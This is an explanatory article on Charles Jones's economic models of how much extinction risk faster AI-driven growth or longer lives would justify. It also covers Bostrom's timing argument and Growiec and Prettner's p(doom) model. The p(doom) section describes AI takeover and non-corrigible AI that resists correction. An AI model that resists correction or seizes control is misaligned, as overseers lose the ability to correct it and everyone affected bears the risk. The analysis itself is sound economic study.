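# Charles Jones's economic models of AI growth and extinction risk

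## What is Jones asking, and what tools does he use to answer?

Charles I. Jones is a Stanford economist who studies long-run growth. Since 2023 he has used the ordinary tools of his field to analyze artificial intelligence, which might make people far richer and might also kill all of them. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) writes that AI could raise living standards by more than electricity or the internet did, and that its dangers may exceed those of nuclear weapons. He asks under what conditions a society should carry on with such a technology or stop.

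The gains and dangers of AI are hard to separate. A system that out-thinks human researchers might both transform the economy and threaten the species, while a chatbot that drafts emails will do neither. The worlds with the largest gains may therefore also be the riskiest. Jones contrasted AI with nuclear technology, which never offered gains on that scale, in a lecture summarised by Markus' Academy, a Princeton series.

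Jones uses "existential risk" to mean the probability that AI kills every human. His models do not count milder disasters, such as a permanent dictatorship or a wrecked economy. He does not claim to know the probability. The answer depends on numbers that nobody knows precisely, and he builds small models to find out which of them matter most.

### The papers and their author

Growth economists try to explain why living standards rise, and how fast. American income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, through electrification, the car and the computer. AI might break that pattern because growth comes from new ideas, and if machines could produce them, the supply of human researchers would no longer limit growth. Before he worked on extinction, Jones studied this possibility with Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones in a paper, first circulated in 2017, that treats AI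 as the latest stage of two centuries of automation.

Jones gave the Princeton lecture on 26 May 2023 and issued the working paper that November. His page, *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones*, lists an April 2024 revision that changed the second of the paper's two models. *AER: Insights* published the final version, *The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024), that December. In his next paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025), he takes AI's development as given and asks how much to spend on making it safer. In most of the cases he tries, he can justify spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year.

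Jones (2026), *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, is a broader essay published in the Summer 2026 issue of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. Its main idea is the "weak link," meaning that a production process can go no faster than its slowest essential step. Computers invert matrices very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. The journal's managing editor draws the conclusion stated in the title of his Conversable Economist post, *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). Though weak links slow growth, they may increase risk, because an attacker needs to break only one of them, for instance by using AI to hack the financial system. If Jones is right, serious harm could arrive well before the large economic gains. This is a more worrying prospect than the one in the 2023 paper, where a single technology brings both.

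Since 30 June 2026, Jones has been on leave from Stanford as a paid employee of Anthropic, the AI company that develops the Claude models. In a disclosure published with the essay's Chinese translation, Jones (2026), *AI与我们的经济未来*, he also says that Anthropic first approached him about a job when the essay was already in proofs. By that account, the job came too late to influence the essay or the papers of 2023 and 2025, but it is relevant to whatever he publishes next.

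He also has a public role as a co-leader of the Federal Reserve's group on productivity and jobs, according to *Stanford economist Charles Jones named to Federal Reserve task force*, from SIEPR, a Stanford policy institute. The two positions already conflict. When the group's subject came up at a San Francisco Fed event in November 2026, Jones sat in the audience and did not speak. His co-leader Marc Andreessen explained that Anthropic was preparing to go public, according to Brown (2026) in *Tech leaders tell Fed chairman Warsh how AI could transform the economy*.

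### A planner who gambles

Jones assumes that the decision about AI is made by a social planner, an imaginary decision-maker who chooses whatever maximizes everyone's total well-being. Companies and governments make the real decisions and have other aims, so the planner's choice is a standard for judging their decisions, not a prediction of them. Jones also doesn't address how anyone would shut AI down.

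Because the outcome is uncertain, the planner maximises expected utility. Utility is well-being expressed as a number, and expected utility is calculated by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Suppose a safe option gives a utility of 8, while a gamble gives a 90 percent chance of 10 and a 10 percent chance of death, which has a utility of 0. The gamble's expected utility is 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the planner takes it. If the chance of survival drops to 75 percent, the expected utility falls to 7.5 and the planner declines.

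The planner also gives less weight to utility in later years. With a discount rate of ρ, a year of well-being t years from now counts e^(−ρt) times as much as a year today. At 1 percent a year, well-being 70 years away counts about half as much. A constant utility u that lasts forever adds up to u/ρ, which is a hundred years' worth at that rate. The lower the discount rate, the more a planner thinks extinction would destroy.

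What remains is a rule that turns consumption into utility. Jones uses a standard one with an added constant. For a person who consumes c a year,

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ) if γ is not 1, and

u(c) = ū + log c if γ = 1.

Gamma (γ), the risk aversion coefficient, sets how quickly marginal utility diminishes, or how much less an extra dollar is worth to people as they get richer. In this formula, an extra dollar is worth c^(−γ), where c is consumption. When someone's consumption doubles, the next dollar is worth half as much to them if γ is 1, a quarter as much if γ is 2, and an eighth as much if γ is 3. People with a high γ are cautious about gambling because the winnings would add little to their utility.

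In the log case, where γ = 1, utility has no upper limit, although it climbs very slowly. When γ is greater than 1, the term c^(1−γ)/(1−γ) is negative and shrinks toward zero as consumption grows, so utility rises toward ū and never passes it. Economists call this bounded utility. Even infinite consumption, which is what Jones means by a singularity, would give a person a well-being of only ū. Much of what follows in his models depends on whether utility is bounded, including whether the planner would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction.

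### Why death is zero

The constant ū matters when a choice involves death, though in most of economics it would not. Someone choosing between saving and spending compares the utility of one level of consumption with that of another, and adding 7 to both changes nothing. In *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* (2007), Robert Hall and Jones credit the economist Sherwin Rosen with the point that if lifetime utility is utility per year multiplied by the number of years, the level of yearly utility determines what an additional year is worth.

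Jones sets the utility of death at zero, which he can do because the zero point of a utility scale is arbitrary, like that of a temperature scale. A life worth living must then have positive utility. Without the constant ū, the formula with γ = 2 would reduce to −1/c, which is negative at every level of consumption, and the planner would conclude that everybody is better off dead. Jones adds a ū large enough to prevent this, and bases its size on what people pay to stay alive.

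### What a year of life is worth

The value of a statistical life measures what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of dying, scaled up to one death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. American policymakers use roughly this figure.

Jones applies the $10 million value of a life to a 40-year-old with about 40 years left, which gives $250,000 a year. Consumption per person in the United States is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth a little over six times what a person consumes in it, and Jones rounds to 6. This estimate is rough because it treats all 40 years alike, whereas *The Value of Changes in Life Expectancy* (Rosen, 1988) estimated that the value of removing a risk falls quickly with age. Still, the number is based on how people treat real risks,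 and no one has comparable evidence for the probability of extinction.

In the model, the same quantity is

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c).

The numerator is the utility of a year alive. Dividing it by u′(c), the utility of one more dollar, converts it into dollars, and dividing by c expresses it in years of consumption. If every dollar added the same utility and ū were zero, v would equal 1, and a year of life would be worth what a person spends in it. v exceeds 1 because the first few thousand dollars, which buy food and shelter, add far more utility than later ones.

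Whether v rises with income depends on γ. As people get richer, u(c) goes up. The bottom line, u′(c) × c, works out to c^(1−γ), which stays at 1 in the log case and falls when γ is above 1. So v rises in both cases, but at very different speeds. Filling in the formula gives v(c) = ū + log c for γ = 1, and v(c) = ūc^(γ−1) + 1/(1−γ) for higher values. If today's American consumption is 1 and v is 6 at that point, ū has to be 6 when γ is 1, 7 when γ is 2, and 6.5 when γ is 3. The rest is arithmetic:

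| Consumption (US today = 1) | Utility, γ = 1 | Utility, γ = 2 | Utility, γ = 3 | v, γ = 1 | v, γ = 2 | v, γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 6.7 | 6.5 | 6.4 | 6.7 | 13 | 25.5 |
| 10 | 8.3 | 6.9 | 6.5 | 8.3 | 69 | 649.5 |
| Infinite | no limit | 7.0 | 6.5 | no limit | no limit | no limit |

With γ = 2, the richest life imaginable is only a sixth better than an average American's today. Hall and Jones think the evidence favours a γ above 1, and macroeconomists commonly assume one. But the evidence comes from choices people make at the incomes they actually have, so this limit on how good life can get is a strong claim that relies on extrapolating to much higher incomes.

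The formula also implies that life is worse than death below some level of consumption. Jones (2010), in a draft of *Life and Growth*, notes this but dismisses it, saying the level is very low for plausible numbers. With the 2023 numbers it is not so low. Utility reaches zero at a seventh of American consumption, or about $5,700 a year, when γ is 2, and at roughly $11,000 when γ is 3. Billions of people live on less and prefer to go on living. The flaw matters little where AI only raises consumption from the American level. It matters more when Jones uses the same curve to argue that people in the poorest countries would be more willing than rich people to gamble on AI. That is believable, but the curve is no guide to how much more willing they would be.

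### From hospital bills to Russian roulette

The idea that life gains value faster than income predates Jones's work on AI. Rosen worked out that removing a risk of death at a given age is worth the expected value of all the later enjoyment, net of its cost, that a person would otherwise lose. Hall and Jones applied the idea to health care, which rose from 5.2 percent of American spending in 1950 to 15.4 percent in 2000. They argued that a country growing richer could sensibly choose this increase, which many people saw as waste. A third car adds little for someone who already has two, while an extra year of life gives that person more time to enjoy everything else. Their model usually put the best share of spending on health above 30 percent by the middle of this century.

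If people should spend more on health as they get richer, perhaps they should also want safer inventions. Jones (2016) explores this idea in *Life and Growth*. His 2010 draft opens with the Cuban missile crisis, when President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war between one in three and even, and compares growth to a game of Russian roulette. Nearly every new idea makes people richer, but occasionally one might kill a great many of them. Jones asks whether a society should ever decide it is rich enough and stop pursuing new ideas.

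In the simplest version each generation picks a growth rate g, knowing that faster growth brings a higher death rate. Write k for how deadly growth is. The best choice satisfies

1 + g = 1 / (k × v(c)).

With γ = ½ and ū = 0, v stays at 2 however rich people become. If k is 0.1, consumption grows fivefold every generation, forever, and people accept the deaths that come with this growth. With γ at 1 or above, v rises with consumption, so each generation chooses slower growth than the last until growth stops. This happens even with log utility (γ = 1), which has no upper bound.

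Jones did not think it was realistic for growth to stop completely. In a richer version of the model, scientists can work either on ideas that raise consumption or on ideas that save lives, and the planner moves more of them to life-saving ideas as people grow wealthier. Growth slows but does not end, falling in one illustration from 4 percent a year to 1 percent. In his 2023 model of AI, Jones kept the utility function and the rising value of life but left out the scientists working on safety. The planner can use the AI or refuse it, but cannot fund work to make it less dangerous.

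## How much extinction risk would faster growth justify?

In Jones's first model, the planner decides how long to run the AI. While it runs, consumption grows at a rate g, say 10 percent a year, and humanity faces an annual extinction risk δ. After T years, consumption per person has risen from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and the probability that humanity has survived is e^(−δT).

To keep the algebra short, Jones assumes that all the growth and all the danger arrive at once. Survivors then consume c = c₀e^(gT) every year forever, so T measures how hard a society pushes the technology more than it measures calendar time. With N people and a discount rate of ρ, expected welfare is

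e^(−δT) × (N/ρ) × u(c₀e^(gT)).

Running the AI slightly longer puts a further fraction δ of this total at risk. In return, it raises each survivor's yearly utility by the extra consumption, g × c, multiplied by what an extra dollar is worth, u′(c). The planner carries on as long as

g × c × u′(c) > δ × u(c).

Dividing both sides by δ × c × u′(c) leaves v(c), the value of a year of life, on the right. The planner therefore stops when

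v(c) = g/δ.

N and ρ drop out because they scale the gains and the losses equally. The answer then depends on how growth compares with the value of a year of life, v. As people get richer, v rises, and eventually faster growth no longer justifies the extinction risk.

### Forty years of AI, or none

Jones sets growth (g) at 10 percent and the annual extinction risk (δ) at 1 percent, so g/δ is 10. The planner stops using AI when the value of a year of life, which starts at 6, reaches 10.

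With log utility and today's consumption set to 1, v(c) = 6 + log c, which reaches 10 when consumption has grown by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. By comparison, American income per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870. At 10 percent annual growth, the 55-fold increase takes 40 years, and the chance of surviving that long is e^(−0.4), or 67 percent. With γ = 2, v(c) = 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption is only 57 percent higher than today.

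| γ | Years of AI | Consumption (today = 1) | Total extinction risk | Safe rise in consumption of equal value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log) | 40 | 55 | 33% | 102% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% | 9% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% | 5% |

The last column, which follows from Jones's formulas, shows how little the planner gains from these gambles. In the log case, survivors have a utility of 10, so the expected utility is 0.67 × 10 = 6.7, compared with 6 for leaving the AI off. Safely doubling today's incomes would also give a utility of about 6.7, so the planner would be just as happy with that as with a one-in-three chance of extinction and a 55-fold gain for survivors.

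Oddly, log utility also implies that making the AI safer can raise the total risk of extinction. If engineers halved the annual risk to 0.5 percent, the planner would run the AI for 140 years to get more growth, and the total risk would rise to 50 percent. With γ = 2, the same improvement would raise the total risk only from 4 percent to 5 percent.

If the annual risk is 2 percent, g/δ is 5, which is less than the 6 that a year of life is already worth, so the planner never turns the AI on, whatever γ is. With 10 percent growth, the planner rejects AI at any annual risk above about 1.7 percent. Jones says that his two risk figures, 1 and 2 percent, are "completely made up." Moving from the lower figure to the higher one cuts the log planner's use of AI from 40 years to none.

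### A single decision

Jones's second model does not need an assumed risk. Society either adopts the AI or refuses it, and adoption carries a one-time risk δ that everybody dies immediately. The planner adopts if

U(no AI) < (1 − δ) × U(AI),

where U is the discounted well-being of everyone, present and future. The risk cutoff is the value of δ at which the two sides are equal:

δ* = 1 − U(no AI)/U(AI).

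Readers can compare this cutoff with their own estimate of the risk. The cutoffs below come from the 2023 working paper, before Jones revised the model.

Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. With AI, consumption either grows by 10 percent a year or becomes infinite at once (the singularity), and the death rate stays at 1 percent in both cases. If AI also lengthened lives, the cutoffs would be much higher. The planner discounts the future at 1 percent a year after allowing for births, and the death rate raises the effective rate to 2 percent.

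When γ = 2, the utility from consumption c is 7 − 1/c. A singularity that makes consumption infinite therefore gives utility of 7 a year forever, which is worth 7/0.02 = 350 when the planner discounts at 2 percent a year. Without AI, utility falls short of 7 by 1/c. This shortfall is 1 today and shrinks by 2 percent a year as people get richer. With discounting, the shortfalls add up to 1/0.04 = 25, so life without AI is worth 325. The planner would accept an extinction risk of at most 25/350, or 7.1 percent, to move from 325 to 350.

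Jones's general formula gives the same answer as 1/7 × 1/2. The 1/7 is the share of utility that infinite wealth could add, because the average American already has 6 of the 7 units that any amount of money could provide. The 1/2 is the part of that gain due to the singularity, since ordinary growth would provide the other half anyway, once the planner has discounted the future.

This is also why 10 percent growth is nearly as good as infinite consumption when utility is bounded. It reduces the total shortfall from 25 to 8.3, two-thirds of the reduction a singularity would achieve. In an interview with his business school's magazine (Stanford GSB, 2024), Jones said that 10 percent growth would be "just as good as a singularity," because everyone would be as rich as Bill Gates. His claim is roughly right if γ is 2 or 3 but badly wrong if utility is close to logarithmic.

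The following table gives Jones's cutoffs for 10 percent growth and a singularity. The row for γ = 1.5 and the column for 5 percent growth apply his formula to cases he did not report.

| γ | 5% growth | 10% growth | Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (near log) | 17% | 35% | 93% |
| 1.5 | 6.3% | 10.3% | 16.7% |
| 2 | 3.2% | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.3% | 1.9% | 2.6% |

### How sure is anyone about γ?

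When γ is exactly 1, the planner would accept any extinction risk below 100 percent for a singularity, because even a tiny chance of infinite utility outweighs everything else. Jones calls this "unappealing" and says it is consistent with economists' usual focus on γ above 1. Rejecting an assumption for this reason is reasonable, but it means choosing γ partly by intuitions about acceptable risk, so the model can't then provide independent support for those intuitions.

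Jones does not estimate γ from data in this paper. Economists estimate it from how people insure themselves, invest and choose their working hours, and these methods give different values. At γ = 1.5, the singularity cutoff is 17 percent, more than twice the cutoff at γ = 2. Disagreement about γ matters most between 1 and 2, where the cutoff falls by more than 90 percentage points as γ rises. It falls by less than 5 points between 2 and 3.

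So knowing that γ is above 1 is not enough to decide whether to accept the risk. Fortune (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. If the true figure were 12 percent, a planner with γ = 2 would refuse even a singularity, while one with γ = 1.5 would accept it. No study of insurance or working hours can measure γ precisely enough to distinguish 1.5 from 2.

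### Slower growth and weak links

Jones chose 10 percent growth to give AI the benefit of the doubt. Some people in the industry expect at least that much, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has suggested 10 to 15 percent a year. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) consider anything above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They think 4 to 5 percent is a more reasonable baseline, and point out that even this would be massive, since incomes double in 15 years at 4.7 percent a year.

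Moll and Imas believe that an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way and that nothing in standard growth theory rules out double-digit growth. But they argue that such growth needs several things to happen together. Automation would have to spread quickly through the whole economy, and AI would have to automate research as well. People would have to keep spending heavily on machine-made goods rather than shifting toward personal services or scarce land. Firms would need buyers for all the extra output, and cyberattacks must not destroy much of the gain. Moll and Imas have bet money that American growth per person will stay below 15 percent in every year through 2033.

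If they are right, Jones's simple model gives a very different answer. With 5 percent growth and a 1 percent annual risk, g/δ is 5, which is less than 6, so the planner never starts using AI, even with log utility. The result is the same for 10 percent growth and a 2 percent risk, because only the ratio matters. The simple model also overstates AI's benefit by assuming no growth without it. If the economy would grow by 2 percent anyway, AI contributes only three of the five percentage points.

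Jones's own argument about weak links also points to slower gains. Making today's software tasks infinitely productive would raise GDP by only about 2 percent, according to Balsinde's (2026) summary of research by Jones and the economist Christopher Tonetti. If AI replaced all cognitive labor, assumed to be half of the economy's inputs, GDP would rise by 19 percent, according to an example from Jones's essay reported by Conversable Economist.

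A single 19 percent gain in consumption would justify very little risk. In the log case, it raises utility from 6 to 6.17, so the planner would accept a one-time extinction risk of just under 3 percent. With γ = 3, the cutoff is 2.4 percent. The shape of the utility curve hardly matters here, though it matters a great deal when incomes might rise 55-fold.

However, weak links might only delay an explosion in growth. If γ = 2 and the singularity arrives 20 years after society takes the risk, the cutoff falls from 7.1 percent to 3.3 percent, because ordinary growth makes people richer in the meantime and the planner discounts the future. The delay could be much longer. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites Jones and Tonetti's paper as suggesting that output will be 4 percent higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable some time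 after 2100. If the singularity arrived in 2100, the cutoff would be about 0.4 percent.

These calculations assume that the danger comes before the reward, as Jones's 2026 essay suggests may happen. The early harms he has in mind, such as an attack on a virology lab, could be terrible without killing everyone, so they do not translate directly into δ. But an economist who accepts both halves of the weak-links argument has reason to use lower cutoffs than those in the 2023 paper.

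### Rich and poor gamblers

The simple model illustrates Jones's point that poorer people would accept more extinction risk for growth than richer people would. With γ = 2, 10 percent growth and a 1 percent annual risk, everyone would want to stop the AI once their consumption reached 1.57 times today's American average. Someone who now consumes half the average would run it for more than 11 years to reach that level, accepting an 11 percent chance of extinction over that time. Someone who already consumes twice the average would not turn it on.

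The example assumes that AI raises everyone's consumption at the same rate. If owners of AI companies collected most of the gains, the poorer person would have far less reason to accept the risk of extinction, which everyone would still bear equally. The planner's single cutoff doesn't reflect this conflict because it describes a society of identical people with average American consumption.

### The one-in-three sentence

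In June 2026, as news spread that Jones was joining Anthropic, critics began circulating a sentence from the 2023 paper. Jones writes there that "with log utility it is optimal" to take a one-in-three chance of ending human existence in exchange for a two-in-three chance of living standards 55 times higher. Miotti (2026), who runs the campaign group ControlAI, posted the sentence on X.

Miotti quoted the sentence accurately, but most readers wouldn't understand the condition about log utility, and it soon disappeared from the story. *«Приемлемая» 33-процентная вероятность вымирания людей* (Коваленко, 2026), on the Ukrainian site Focus, retold an article from the technology site Futurism. Коваленко quoted the sentence too, then said that Jones considers a 33 percent chance of humanity's death acceptable. The Russian gaming site PlayGround.ru ran the headline *Экономист Anthropic назвал "оптимальным"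 риск исчезновения человечества ради сверхразумного ИИ* ("Anthropic's economist called the risk of humanity's extinction for the sake of superintelligent AI 'optimal'"). The site traced the attention to a Financial Times article about Jones's research.

Jones's claim depended on log utility, which he goes on to argue against, and on an annual risk that he made up. Two years before the dispute, he told Stanford GSB that his results were neither predictions nor prescriptions. Economists use "optimal" for whatever scores highest under the assumptions they have chosen. Jones was not giving advice, though he could have expected the word to sound like advice in a sentence about ending human existence.

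Some of the social media users whom Kovalenko quotes objected to using expected utility at all. They argued that a poker player can trust the odds because good bets pay off over many hands, but humanity would get only one hand. However, expected utility is a rule for ranking single gambles, so it does not depend on repetition. The curve of the utility function already reflects how much a person dislikes risking what they have. Someone who finds the one-in-three gamble absurd can reject the log curve, as Jones does, and still use expected utility.

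A better complaint is that AI developers, who make the decision, may tolerate more risk than the public would. Their wealth should make them less tolerant of it. With γ = 2, a person who consumes ten times the American average has a v of 69 and would need growth of 69 percent a year to justify a 1 percent annual risk. Yet Amodei sees a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly" and still thinks the benefits outweigh the risks, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'*. His figure covers more than extinction, so it isn't directly comparable with Jones's cutoffs.

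Competition may explain developers' behavior better than their taste for risk does. TechSpot reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said the company understood the stakes but was locked in a race. By his account, people there believe that nobody else will act responsibly, so they must build the technology themselves. A developer who thinks rivals will go ahead regardless sees little extra danger in joining them and a large loss in staying out. If every developer reasons this way, together they can take a risk that each would refuse if it were deciding for the whole world.

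The public has had little say in whether to take this risk. Coxon's resignation set off an online panic, which Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) attributed to millions of people discovering that AI researchers routinely discuss extinction odds of 10 or 20 percent. These people could not have agreed to a gamble they had only just learned about, though their panic does not measure their γ.

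## What changes if AI lengthens lives or future generations count?

A planner with bounded utility gains little from infinite wealth but a great deal from extra years of life. An AI that could raise growth to 10 percent a year might also cure cancer and heart disease. Jones therefore reruns his one-time gamble with an AI that also cuts the yearly death rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, raising life expectancy from 100 years to 200. With 10 percent growth, the risk cutoff rises from 4.9 percent to 29.0 percent for γ = 2, and from 1.9 percent to 26.5 percent for γ = 3.

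Most of the increase in acceptable extinction risk comes from the lower discount rate. The planner's effective discount rate includes the death rate, so halving mortality cuts it from 2 percent to 1.5 percent. This raises the value of a constant utility u from u/0.02, or 50u, to u/0.015, or about 67u. The planner breaks even at an extinction risk δ where (1 − δ) × 67 = 50, which makes δ = 1 − 1.5/2, or 25 percent. In the full calculation for γ = 2, total utility is 7/0.015 − 1/0.115 = 458 with AI and 325 without it, so the break-even risk is 1 − 325/458, or 29 percent.

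Growth hardly matters when AI also lengthens lives. If AI halved mortality and left growth at 2 percent, the cutoff would still be 25.8 percent. Jones explains that lives saved and lives risked are "in the same units." When γ is 2, more money can add at most one unit of utility to a year that already has six, while an extra year of life adds at least six.

### A patient planner

Longtermists, who give great weight to people in the far future, usually want very little extinction risk. In Jones's model, how much risk they would accept depends on whether AI lengthens lives. For the singularity case, he lowers the discount rate, after allowing for births, from 1 percent to −0.45 percent, which makes the effective rate 0.55 percent with today's mortality.

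If AI brings no cures, the cutoffs fall to 3.1 percent for γ = 2 and 0.9 percent for γ = 3, and they approach zero as the effective discount rate does. Ordinary growth would eventually bring people close to the upper limit of utility, so a patient planner gains little from a singularity that gets them there sooner and would accept only a small risk of losing the whole future.

If AI halves mortality, the effective rate drops to 0.05 percent. A constant stream of utility is then worth 2,000 times its annual value instead of 182 times, so the planner accepts any extinction risk up to 1 − 0.05/0.55, or about 91 percent. This cutoff is sensitive to small changes in the rates. Adding 0.1 percentage points to both rates lowers it to 77 percent, while subtracting 0.05 points from both would make the planner accept any risk short of certain extinction.

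### Added years or added people?

The 91 percent depends on counting people who don't exist yet. A planner who cared only about those now alive would ignore births, and the effective rate would be time preference plus mortality. Even with no time preference, halving mortality would then justify a risk of at most 1 − 0.5/1, or 50 percent. The rest of the 91 percent comes from population growth. Jones holds the birth rate fixed, so halving mortality makes the population grow half a percentage point faster forever. After a thousand years there would be about 148 times as many people as otherwise.

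Jones noticed the problem and offered a second example to show that it isn't important. Suppose N babies arrive each year, each lives for LE years, and nobody discounts the future. Welfare in a typical year is

W = (1 − δ) × N × LE × u(c).

Doubling life expectancy (LE) permanently doubles the population, and the planner would accept a risk of up to 50 percent to achieve it. The population does not keep growing endlessly in this example, so the 91 percent figure no longer applies, but a larger population still counts as a gain. If couples had half as many children once lives were twice as long, the population, N × LE, would not change, and the planner would accept no risk for the longer lives. With the same drop in births, the cutoff in the earlier case with 10 percent growth would return to 4.9 percent.

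This planner adds up years of life regardless of who lives them. Most people would say a death is a loss to the person who dies, even if a birth replaces them. Counting only people now alive respects that intuition but gives no weight to anyone born later. At a 1 percent time preference, it gives the same 25 percent from mortality alone.

### Bostrom's surgery

The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes this approach much further in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), where he asks when people now alive should want AI that far exceeds human abilities. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, since everyone alive will die anyway.

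Bostrom assumes the average person has 40 more years to live without superintelligence. He supposes that with superintelligence, medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching superintelligence raises expected lifespan if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where x is the chance that everyone dies, so the break-even risk is 97 percent. If AI added only 20 years, the break-even risk would be 33 percent.

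This is Jones's mortality calculation with no discounting, no births and a much bigger medical gain. Discounting at 3 percent a year lowers the result considerably, and Jones's formula then gives 44 percent for Bostrom's lifespans.

Both calculations also assume that the second century of life is worth as much as the first. Bostrom points out that few people would flip a coin between doubling their remaining years and dying at once, but Jones's planner is just willing to take that gamble on everyone's behalf. In Bostrom's later models, each extra year is worth less than the one before, with a curvature of 0.26 taken from health economics. Applying that curvature to Jones's coin flip lowers the acceptable risk only from 50 percent to 40 percent.

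Bostrom then allows people to wait while research makes AI safer, but about one person in 40 dies during each year of waiting. In one version he discounts the future at 3 percent and assumes that life after superintelligence is twice as good and that research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. The best delay is then 1.1 years if the initial risk is 20 percent, 8.4 years if it is 50 percent, and 14 years if it is 95 percent. He also expects safety research to go fastest once the finished system exists and people can test it. He therefore advises reaching that point quickly and then pausing, often for months or a few years, before deployment.

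Objections to Bostrom's argument mostly concern what he leaves out. Commenting on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit replied that people now alive want more than healthy years for themselves. They also want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end. Bostrom answered that he was working out one component of a fuller moral view and would not endorse that component on its own. He added that concern for relatives can also be a reason to hurry, as it is for people with elderly parents. Another commenter observed that, by the same reasoning, every past generation should have risked humanity's future for a slim chance of immortality.

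In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom never mentions consent, though a surgeon asks for the patient's consent before operating. Häggström thinks developers should have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence, and he worries that Bostrom's paper will encourage Anthropic's Dario Amodei to press on. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark summarized the paper in *Import AI 445* (Clark 2026) as saying that superintelligence is worth pursuing for human health despite "a non-zero chance" of killing the species. His summary does not convey that risks of 20 percent or more are often acceptable in Bostrom's models.

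Kulveit and Häggström make the stronger argument about what to do. Most parents would not count their children's survival only as extra years in a total. But Bostrom's starting point is sound. People would die because of a delay in curing aging, and a model that leaves out those deaths is incomplete.

### Could the cures come without the risk?

Jones's planner has two options, and only the risky one improves medicine. If safe research or narrower AI tools could also halve mortality, the medical gain would mostly cancel out of the comparison. The table applies Jones's formula to this case, assuming the risky AI produces 10 percent growth.

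| How mortality falls | Cutoff, γ = 2 | Cutoff, γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the risky AI halves it | 29.0% | 26.5% |
| Safe medicine also halves it, 20 years later | 12.3% | 9.7% |
| Safe medicine also halves it, at once | 4.3% | 1.6% |

So the exception depends less on how much AI could improve medicine than on how much sooner it would do so. Bostrom agrees, and writes that if people became confident that the rate of aging would fall by 90 percent within five years without superintelligence, it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching it. He doubts that AI systems just short of superintelligence would cut death rates quickly, because new treatments must pass clinical trials and then reach billions of people. The same delays would slow cures from a superintelligence, but in Jones's model, mortality falls as soon as society adopts the AI.

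### One death in ten, or a one-in-ten chance of extinction?

In Jones's model, losing 10 percent of the population is exactly as bad as a 10 percent chance of losing everyone, because either way each person has a one-in-ten chance of dying. Birth and death rates are also fixed, so a population that loses a tenth of its members stays a tenth smaller than it would otherwise have been. Jones acknowledges that many people see the two risks differently, and that this could justify lower cutoffs.

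They have a good reason, since survivors of a disaster can have more children and rebuild, whereas extinction is permanent. Bostrom's simplest model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* ignores this difference. He says in a footnote that his probability of doom could equally stand for the expected fraction of people who die at launch. By the same arithmetic, the model would favor killing 97 percent of humanity for certain so that the other 3 percent could live for 1,400 years.

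It is less clear how widely people share the instinct. One commenter on Bostrom's paper cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which participants did not find extinction uniquely bad when asked in the plainest way. This somewhat supports Jones's simplification, but a planner who cares about future generations would have reason to reject that simplification regardless of the survey's results.

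### Growiec and Prettner's much lower cutoffs

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach far more cautious conclusions with a utility function from the same family. They argue that growth cannot explode while people still make the important decisions, because human managers and officials would slow the machines down. Explosive growth, in their argument, therefore requires an AI takeover, in which humans lose the power to intervene.

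Their scenarios form a tree. Transformative AI, which can do every valuable task better than people, arrives with probability p₁ and takes over with probability p₂. Its goals conflict with human welfare from the start with probability p₃. If they don't, there is still a probability p₄ that the AI is non-corrigible, meaning that it resists correction when its goals later turn out to be harmful. Adding the two paths to disaster gives

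p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

If every probability is one half, doom is 19 percent likely and a safe boom is 6 percent likely. In the remaining cases, AI never arrives or never takes over, and growth is slower.

Growiec and Prettner then ask what extinction risk a planner with a 3 percent discount rate would accept to raise annual growth from 1.75 percent to 30 percent. At their preferred γ of 1.5, the planner tolerates a 0.28 percent chance of immediate extinction. In a separate exercise, extinction is certain but comes later, and the planner accepts the AI only if humanity has at least 196 years left. The middle columns below show why the 0.28 percent figure is so low. Those columns were calculated by working backward from the published cutoffs and by rerunning the model with Jones's value of a year of life.

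| γ | Immediate risk tolerated | Implied value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Risk tolerated if that value is 6 | Earliest acceptable date of certain extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log) | 45% | 11 | 59% | 42 years |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | about 430 | 16% | 196 years |
| 2 | 0.001% | about 47,000 | 7.8% | 379 years |

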